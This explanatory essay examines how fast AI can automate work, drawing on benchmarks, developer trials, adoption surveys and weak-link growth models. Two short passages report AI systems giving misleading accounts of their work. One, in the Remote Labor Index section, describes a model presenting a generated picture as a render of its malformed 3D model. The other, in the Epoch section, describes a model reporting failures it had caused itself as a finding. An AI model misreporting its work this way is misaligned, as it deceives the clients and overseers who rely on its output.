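Imperfect reliability also weakens Tadepalli's second assumption, that AI can do everything below its horizon. On METR's curve, doubling the horizon cuts the odds of failure by the same proportion at every task length, about a third with the slope implied for Claude Opus 4.5. If people have to do whatever AI gets wrong, their share of the work cannot fall by more than about a third per doubling, however the hours are distributed across task lengths. The 60 percent figure requires a much sharper boundary between success and failure than METR has observed.

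Ho's remaining explanation is that AI systems lack context. He went through emails he had received, including a follow-up to an earlier conversation and a request for feedback. To answer them, an AI system would have needed to know what people had said in person and what Ho wanted. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording most of someone's conversations raises problems of security, privacy and social custom.

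Context also affects how long a task is on METR's scale, because METR times newcomers. An email that takes its author ten minutes would count as a two-day task if a newcomer needed two days of reading and asking around to write it. Counting working hours by how long experienced staff take therefore makes ordinary jobs look shorter, and easier to automate, than they are.

For the same reason, AI cannot take over long projects simply by splitting them into short pieces. Ho rejected as absurd the argument that a system able to do every one-second task could do everything. Each piece depends on what happened in the others, and when the result is bad, it is hard to tell which piece caused the problem.

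### Tests on occupational tasks

Researchers have since tested AI on work from many occupations, and the largest of these tests suggests that task length matters much less outside software. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. All were at least partly text-based, and GPT-4 had judged that AI could save at least 10 percent of the time they take. The researchers turned them into about 12,000 concrete assignments, most of which would take a person between one and ten hours, and gave each to five of 41 AI models. Workers with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

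Across all models, 60 percent of the answers met that standard, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Models were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed on a task ten times as long. In roughly half of the occupational groups, length made no statistically detectable difference. Errors in the workers' time estimates would make length seem to matter less, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain why their results differ from METR's. They thought the difference more likely came from the kind of task, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs are open-ended.

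The doubling time is a poor guide to automation when the curve is this flat. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 131 days, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Doubling a task's length hardly makes it harder, so a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task that AI can do at a given rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

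In their results, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. In the table's terms, each year AI became able to do 22 to 27 percent of the tasks it had still been failing. The pace was similar for tasks of five minutes and of 24 hours, so counting tasks or hours makes little difference. This annual rate is probably the best available estimate of how quickly the human-only share of text-based work was falling. It is more than ten times the historical automation rate, but well below every rate in the table.

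The estimate covers models released up to the third quarter of 2025. At the estimated pace, AI would complete 88 to 97 percent of these tasks acceptably by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing so fast. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026, which makes that bound less secure. However, the prompts contained all the information each task required, so the tests avoided the problem of context that Ho describes. Mertens and colleagues also left out work that depends on opening files, using software or talking with people over several rounds.

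The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because AI must deliver a whole project. Human judges compare its work with a freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 46 percent of the failed projects were amateurish, and 36 percent were incomplete, with files missing or videos cut short.

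By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but the share of projects AI could not complete fell by only about a seventh, from 97.5 to 84.2 percent. Some of the gain came from giving the newer models more professional software, larger budgets and a second AI system that criticised their work before they submitted it.

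Length was a poor predictor of success on these projects, too. Success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that time-horizon analysis does not work for them. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but current models still can't do it. Yet they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A longer horizon on METR's tasks may still accompany progress on freelance work, since the same model improvements can drive both. But knowing how many hours of work are in projects of a given length does not let anyone predict which projects AI will take over next.

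Scores on GDPval are much higher. In this test, AI systems produce typical pieces of professional work, and experts compare them with a human professional's versions. When the test launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47 percent of tasks, CoinGeek reported. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that scores were improving roughly linearly over time. The best system on the Remote Labor Index scored only 2.5 percent around the time of the launch. Its freelance projects are longer, but length made no difference among them, so the gap more likely comes from the kind of work, such as animation, architectural drawings and 3D models.

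Later GDPval results are harder to convert into a share of work because some rank AI models against one another instead of against people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on a version called GDPval-AA v2, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. The score is an Elo rating, as in chess. It ranks the model above its rivals but does not measure how often it matches a professional on these tasks.

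Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to accompany real usefulness. But the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions. Newer tests are getting closer to ordinary work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from 36 further occupations, with a median length of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks. A typical task comes with six source files instead of one, so finding the relevant information is a larger part of the work.

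### Work that software cannot reach

All these tests leave out physical labour. Mertens and colleagues found the highest success rate of any occupational group, 69 percent, in installation, maintenance and repair, but that rate covers only the written part of those jobs, not physical repairs such as fixing a boiler. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service.

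Ho cites an estimate that tasks people can do remotely make up about 35 percent of tasks in the US economy. If AI could do only those, the human-only share could never fall below 65 percent. Even if each doubling covered 60 percent of the remaining remote work, the human-only share of the whole economy would fall from 100 percent to 79, then 71, then 67, and barely move after that. The rate of automation across the economy would therefore fall rapidly even though the rate within remote work stayed constant.

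To get past that floor, AI would need robots. Barak saw no fundamental reason why the complexity of tasks robots can do should grow much more slowly than it has for other AI systems, but he knew of no data on this. He expected the cost of robots to fall more slowly than the cost of other AI systems, since someone has to build each robot, whereas a company can run another copy of a model on any available chip.

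## From what AI can do to what it is used for

An AI system that can do a task saves no labour until someone hands the task over and gets back work they can use. Handing it over takes effort and money that tests of capability don't measure. Someone has to give the system access, check its output, reorganise other work around it and answer for its mistakes. Firms often have to invest in data, software and training first. Better models reduce some of these requirements much more than others.

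### The cost of handing work over

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI. But an affordable system still needs access to the files, accounts and messages that a task depends on. A hospital, for example, has the same reasons to protect patient records however capable the model is.

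Checking the output takes time even when the output is good. Suppose that a task takes T minutes by hand, and that instructing the AI and checking its answer take c minutes. The answer is acceptable with probability p, and otherwise the person does the whole task again. On average,

time saved = pT − c

If a task takes a person an hour, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes 20 minutes, AI saves time only if it succeeds more than a third of the time, since the person has to do the task themselves when it fails. At 50 percent success, the rate that defines the task horizon, AI saves an average of 10 minutes per task. At 100 percent it saves 40 minutes, which makes the person three times as fast, and any further gain has to come from checking less.

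People check AI results less once they trust them, but that trust requires very high reliability. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports a best score of 92.4 percent. The most consistent model therefore gets about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once.

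Mistakes can also become harder to spot as the output looks better. In one design project from the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the model itself was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, but the center concluded that it still needed human judges.

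Reorganising the work depends less on the technology. Automatic telephone switchboards date from the 1880s, yet about 180,000 operators were still connecting calls by hand in the 1930s, according to an article from the US think tank AEI, *To understand AI adoption, focus on the interdependencies*. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting and billing around manual switching, so it could not simply swap the switchboards, even for better ones.

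Liability probably changes least. An engineer who signs a bridge design is liable for it, no matter who or what did the calculations. Better models make fewer errors, and a long record of few errors might persuade insurers and regulators to accept less human review. But that record takes years to build, and a firm that switches to a new model every few months has to rebuild part of it.

AI helps with some parts of investment in data, software and training more than others. It can write much of the software that connects it to a firm's systems, but it helps less with deciding which department gives up staff or persuading people to share what they know with a system that may replace them.

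### Trials with software developers

Programmers have good access to AI and can test much of its output automatically, so they should be among the first to save time. METR (2026) has tried twice to measure how much they save. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on 246 issues in their own projects, the same issues Tadepalli later used to check his task lengths. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each issue. Issues took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

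One likely reason for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects well. Familiarity shortens the time it takes to do a task by hand more than the time it takes to explain the task to an AI system and read its output.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

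By then many developers did not want to work without AI, which undermined the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

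The missing tasks are mostly those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more confidently describes the acceleration from recent models as material. A speed-up is plausible, but the trial cannot reliably show how large it is.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. They estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was running. That trial found that AI slowed developers down. The trial and the survey covered different people, but METR has reason to be sceptical of such answers. Its own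 staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. If they are roughly right, some people are saving a great deal of time. But people who build an AI programming tool are probably unusually good at using one.

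### What a year of model progress is worth

METR's trials compared work with and without AI, but they could not isolate the effect of a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 models. Their assigned tasks, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of an experiment, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

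Across the 13 models combined, AI raised base pay per minute, which depends only on speed, by 81 percent. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. At that rate, halving the time would take a little over eight years, during which METR's task horizon would double 23 times.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because half-hour tasks are a poor test of whether a model can do day-long ones, and participants had only a text chatbot with limited tools. Completion times fell by 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing, but by only 4.8 percent, a result statistically indistinguishable from zero, for tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

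Merali also graded what the models produced without human help on the analysis and writing tasks. The weaker models scored about 3.5 out of 7, the same as people working alone, and the best scored above 6. Yet people working with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. The pay scheme may explain part of this, since it rewarded speed and offered nothing extra for a grade above 5. Even so, most of the improvement in the models' own work was lost when a person took part. A firm could recover it only by redesigning the person's job.

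From these results Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent in ten years, or 1.8 percent a year. The calculation borrows a formula from Acemoglu:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × saving on those tasks × labour's share of costs

The exposed share is 19.9 percent, a 2023 estimate, and labour's share is 57 percent. For the middle term, the productivity gain on exposed tasks, Merali starts from the 81 percent gain and compounds the 8 percent annual time saving for five years, to the midpoint of the decade. Workers would then be 175 percent more productive on those tasks, and 0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 gives 20 percent.

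But the middle term in the formula should be the fraction of cost saved. A worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 36 percent of the original time, a saving of 64 percent. Using 0.64 gives a gain of about 7 percent. The gain could not exceed 11 percent even if AI did every exposed task for free.

Merali also assumes that people use AI for every exposed task, on the grounds that running the models costs very little compared with a professional's wages. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only about 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. That discount reduces 7 percent to 1.7 percent, or less than 0.2 percent a year. Cheap computing is a weak reason to drop the discount, because most of the cost of handing work over to AI is people's time.

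Other assumptions lower the estimate. Merali keeps the exposed share fixed for the whole decade, although longer horizons should expose more work to AI, and he leaves out any effect of AI on research. He therefore thinks even 20 percent may be too low. The experiment supports the 8 percent annual time saving on short tasks far better than it supports any figure for the whole economy.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

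In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in early 2026, Ho tested whether AI could take over whole assignments from his job at Epoch AI, and it failed every one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have started again. Another system copied part of an article onto a website but had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave a 5 percent chance that AI could write a publishable article by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50 percent around late 2028 or early 2029.

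Epoch extended the test in October to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work against the standards it sets for its staff.

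The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not put AI 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

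Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason AI's economic effects trail its test scores, since work that is 65 percent right still needs someone to find and fix the rest. The same reasoning implies that automation can come suddenly once a model meets the full standard. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

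*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude's score rose by about 17 points in a month, but Epoch did not gain another task it could hand over completely. A few tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and a firm with lower standards might already have accepted some of the work.

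### Tasks that depend on one another

Calculations such as Merali's treat each task separately and add up the savings. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that this is wrong when the quality of the final product depends on every task at once. In their model the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product, as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

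Automating some of a worker's tasks can raise output by freeing time for the others. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between four tasks and produces output worth $100. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the output is proportional to the product of the four qualities. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises to 100 × (4/3)³, or $237. If machines take over two tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the remaining two, and output rises to 100 × 2², or $400.

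Now suppose each machine costs $140 a day. One machine leaves the firm with $97, less than before, while two leave it with $120. A manager who judged each task separately would automate neither. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, so adoption can jump even when the machines improve smoothly.

The effect can also work against automation. If the machines cost nothing but do their tasks only half as well as the worker used to, automating one task raises output from $100 to $119, and automating a second brings it back to $100. Once the first task is automated, the worker does the remaining tasks better than before, so the next machine has to meet a higher standard.

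Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. All of this depends on people using the time they save to do the rest of their work better. Merali's participants mostly used it to finish sooner, though the pay scheme encouraged that. The example also assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, which is optimistic for most work. The argument is a good reason to distrust sums of separate savings, but it doesn't establish whether those sums are too high or too low.

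### How far AI has spread

Many people expect AI to spread faster than electricity or computers did, which took decades to change how firms worked. AI runs on computers and internet connections that most firms already have, and it can help firms adopt it by writing software, converting old records and training staff.

Adoption surveys allow a partial test. The Census Bureau asks US firms whether they use AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) also weights the answers by employment. Gallup surveys employees and reports the results in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and McKinsey surveys companies for *The state of AI in 2026*.

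| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 2026 | 37% |

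A quarter of US firms were using AI by the time Fortune reported the Census figures in December 2026, up about seven percentage points in a year. At that growth rate, the share would double in roughly two years. Comparisons with figures from before November 2025 overstate the growth because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Census Bureau had previously asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". About 9 percent of firms used AI by that narrower definition in mid-2025.

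Firms now predict their own AI adoption well. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. In late 2025 just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the expected share at 20 to 23 percent over the following months, so the latest share, a quarter of firms, is slightly ahead of plan. This fits steady, slightly accelerating growth rather than a sudden wave of adoption.

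Large firms still use AI much more than small ones, even though both can buy the same subscriptions. This suggests that equipment has not been the main obstacle. Part of the gap arises because a firm with thousands of employees counts as a user even if only a few of them use AI. Differences between industries are harder to attribute to this way of counting. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use AI, over twice the overall share. Their work suits current models better, and they have the staff to connect AI to their systems. Low prices alone have not spread AI use evenly.

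The profit figure has not risen since McKinsey's previous survey, even though more people use AI at work. This suggests that much of the new use is still too light to affect a firm's profits. Profit is an imperfect measure, though, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers, and some firms will have spent their savings on the transition.

None of these surveys measures the automation rate, since a firm counts as a user whether AI drafts one email or runs a department. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so existing users may be increasing their use faster than new firms are adopting AI. As a rough illustration, suppose the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily each save one hour in eight. That would save 2 percent of all employees' working hours, slightly more than one year of automation at the historical rate of 1.7 percent. In the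 tests by Mertens and colleagues, by contrast, AI became able to do 22 to 27 percent of the remaining text-based tasks each year.

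## Weak-link production: why one fast-improving part adds little

When machines take over a task, it can quickly become cheap and plentiful. The effect on total output depends on how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant that doubles its ovens but keeps the same two cooks will serve a few more meals, but nowhere near twice as many.

### A two-task economy

Imagine an economy that makes everything from two tasks, design and construction. Machines do the design, and the amount they produce doubles every year. People do the construction, and the amount never changes. If both tasks have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output is

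Y = 2DC / (D + C)

where D is the amount of design and C the amount of construction. Both start at 1.

| Year | Design | Output | Growth in output | Design's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |

Output never passes 2, however much design the machines produce. After the fourth year, all later doublings together can add only another 6 percent.

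Design's share of spending shrinks because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. By the fourth year the economy has 16 times as much design as construction, but a unit of design costs only 1/256 as much, so spending on design is a sixteenth of spending on construction. Design still grows by 100 percent a year, but it makes up a shrinking share of the economy. Construction has not improved, yet it now takes 94 percent of spending. As Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026, weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns.

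### What the elasticity does

For any number of tasks, the formula is

Y = [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, describes how buyers respond to prices. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, they use σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0.5, a task that gets 1 percent cheaper attracts only half a percent more use, so total spending on it falls.

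The next table shows output in the same two-task economy with other elasticities.

| σ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4.00 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 3.66 | 6.25 | none |

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the design term in the formula shrinks towards zero as the machines produce more design, until only construction limits output. At σ = 0, the two tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra design adds nothing.

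When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, the formula becomes a weighted product of the tasks. Each task keeps a constant share of spending, and output in the example grows by 41 percent a year forever. When the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards the task that is getting cheaper, growth speeds up, and the economy could produce output without any construction.

The first year's results range only from 25 to 46 percent across the table, so people could not tell from a short period of rapid progress in one task which kind of economy they live in. By the fourth year, output is 1.35 in one case and 6.25 in another. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in their model, and that choice needs separate evidence.

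### From cost disease to AI

In 1967 William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of GDP while slow ones expand. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) gives agriculture and manufacturing as examples of shrinking sectors. A string quartet still needs four musicians, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity is rising, so concerts become relatively expensive. Baumol called this the cost disease. Total growth is an average of sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of GDP, so the cost disease gives slow sectors more influence over it.

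Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, the basis of Gans and Goldfarb's model of automation, has a different kind of ceiling. Both multiply the qualities of the tasks, which by itself would allow endless gains from improving one task, as the row for σ = 1 shows. But Kremer measured each quality as a percentage of perfection, so the gains from a task end once it is done perfectly. If a product needs ten tasks and workers do each at 90 percent, it keeps only 35 percent of its potential value. Perfecting one task raises that to 39 percent, and perfecting nine raises it to 90 percent.

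Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, used weak links to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Intermediate goods, the inputs that firms buy from other firms, make up about half the value of output. A 1 percent rise in every firm's productivity therefore eventually raises output by about 2 percent, because firms also supply one another with more inputs. Problems spread the same way. A draft of the paper, *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links*, cautions that the effects of weak links are often smaller than expected because people find substitutes. For example, a factory with an unreliable power supply can buy a generator.

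Aghion and his co-authors then combined Baumol's idea with automation. In their model, what is "essential and yet hard to improve" can hold growth down even as machines take over more tasks, but growth can explode if machines take over everything, including research. They expressed automation's effect using the fraction of tasks machines do, which is hard to observe, while Jones and Tonetti use cost shares, which economists can estimate from national accounts.

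### Hulten's theorem and the ten-year forecasts

For small improvements, σ makes no difference. A result from the economist Charles Hulten states that

TFP growth = cost share × cost saving

If software accounts for 2 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper to produce, the economy saves 0.2 percent of its costs and can make about 0.2 percent more with the same workers and machines. The elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs matters only once the improvement is large enough to change software's share of costs.

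Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to turn results from small experiments with AI into a forecast for the economy. The formula multiplies four inputs to get the gain in TFP over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel's range |
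|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Exposure accounts for the biggest difference between the two estimates, a factor of three. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks a language model could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel's comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. That study measured the share of tasks exposed, and Aghion and Bunel assumed the share of GDP would be similar.

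The next factor, 2.2, comes from the share of exposed tasks where AI is cost-effective. Both estimates use the same study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel point out that this assumes the cost of AI will not fall. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they had in recent years, the share reaches about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halve every year, it reaches 80 percent.

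The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the choice of experiments. Acemoglu averages the gains of customer service staff and of professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because he considered its task too narrow. For customer service, Aghion and Bunel also use the gain after several months, about 25 percent, instead of the first month's 14 percent.

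Aghion and Bunel have the better case on the cost of AI, because Acemoglu holds the technology of the early 2020s fixed for a decade. But their estimate still treats computing, rather than people's time, as the main expense. The 60 percent exposure figure is also generous, since AI can have abilities a job requires and still be unable to do much of the job.

A third application of the framework, Anthropic's Economic Index, uses data on how people use Claude and gives a still higher estimate, a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). People probably bring Claude the tasks on which it saves them the most time, so these data are likely to overstate the saving on an average exposed task.

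None of these forecasts comes close to explosive growth, and the formula cannot produce it with savings of this size. Even if every task in the economy were exposed to AI and using it paid for itself in all of them, a 40 percent saving in labour costs would raise TFP by 23 percent in ten years, or about 2 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel add that the effect is temporary, since growth returns to its old rate once every firm has adopted AI. They leave out AI's effect on research, which could raise growth permanently.

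*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises Acemoglu for leaving out two sources of growth. One is better machines for tasks that machines already do, such as an algorithm that improves search results without using more computing power. The other is new tasks for people, such as programming after computers were invented. Leaving these out lowers his estimate, but weak links limit how much better machines can add. The effect of new tasks is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti note that when every task is essential, adding one can easily reduce output, because it is one more task that can hold up production. They instead treat most inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

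### Infinitely productive machines

Hulten's theorem is unreliable for very large improvements, so Jones and Tonetti consider the most extreme one. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction s of all costs. Let M be the output of those tasks and R the output of the rest, and write e for the exponent (σ−1)/σ, which is negative. With weights a and b,

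Yᵉ = aRᵉ + bMᵉ

As M becomes infinite, Mᵉ falls to zero, so the new output Y′ satisfies Y′ᵉ = aRᵉ. In a competitive economy, the remaining tasks' share of costs before the change was aRᵉ / Yᵉ, which equals 1 − s. Dividing the new output by the old therefore gives

Y′ / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. An infinite amount of it would raise GDP by 0.9 percent if σ = 0.3, 2 percent if σ = 0.5, and 6 percent if σ = 0.75. Jones's rule of thumb, that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP, corresponds to σ = 0.5.

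Cognitive work accounts for a much larger share of GDP. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer, which makes s one third. Infinitely productive machines would then raise GDP by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (the paper prints 18), by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 238 percent at σ = 0.75. A moderate disagreement about σ can therefore change the predicted gain from nine years of normal US growth to more than a tripling of output.

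A lower σ can also offset the effect of a much larger share. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), summarizing Jones's 2026 essay, cites a 19 percent gain in GDP from replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, the value that *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives for the Jones and Tonetti model. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

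### If the freed workers move

The calculation holds R, the output of the remaining tasks, fixed. It therefore assumes that when machines take over a third of the economy's work, the people who used to do that work all stay idle. They are free to do something else, so the 19 percent gain leaves out whatever they would produce.

A short derivation, which goes beyond Jones and Tonetti's example, gives the gain if they don't. Before the change, the remaining tasks used a fraction 1 − s of all workers and capital. If everything freed by automation moves into those tasks and is as productive there as what they already use, their inputs rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and so does R. Once machines have made the other tasks unlimited, total output is proportional to R. The earlier gain is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − s), which adds 1 to the exponent:

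Y′ / Y = (1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

The same exponent appears in an appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper, for labour that automation concentrates on fewer tasks.

| σ | Software, others fixed | Software, all inputs move | Cognitive work, others fixed | Cognitive work, all inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

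Moving workers to the remaining tasks matters most when σ is low, because the economy then has the greatest need for more of those tasks. Even at σ = 0, where infinite cognitive work alone would add nothing to output, the remaining tasks would gain 50 percent more workers and machines, and output would rise by 50 percent. In his Stanford talk, Jones said that making 17 of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links cost the same and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if no workers or machines move from those 17 links to the other three, and 15-fold if all of them move.

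The gain reaches its upper limit only if all the freed inputs move to other work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, including caring for a patient with dementia overnight, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. An accountant could learn some of these jobs, but it would take years, and many accountants would retire first or refuse. In the cognitive-work example at σ = 0.3, each tenth of the freed inputs that moves successfully adds about 6 percentage points to the gain, and output rises by 49 percent if half of them move.

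The derivation also treats workers and capital as interchangeable, but automating cognitive work frees only workers. Suppose all the freed workers move into the remaining human jobs, and nobody builds more machines for the tasks machines already did. The number of people in those jobs doubles, capital becomes the scarcest input, and at σ = 0.3 output rises by 48 percent. Wages fall by more than 60 percent, while income from the existing capital nearly quadruples. Such returns would give investors a strong reason to build more machines, and output would then rise further. Land is harder to expand, and Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

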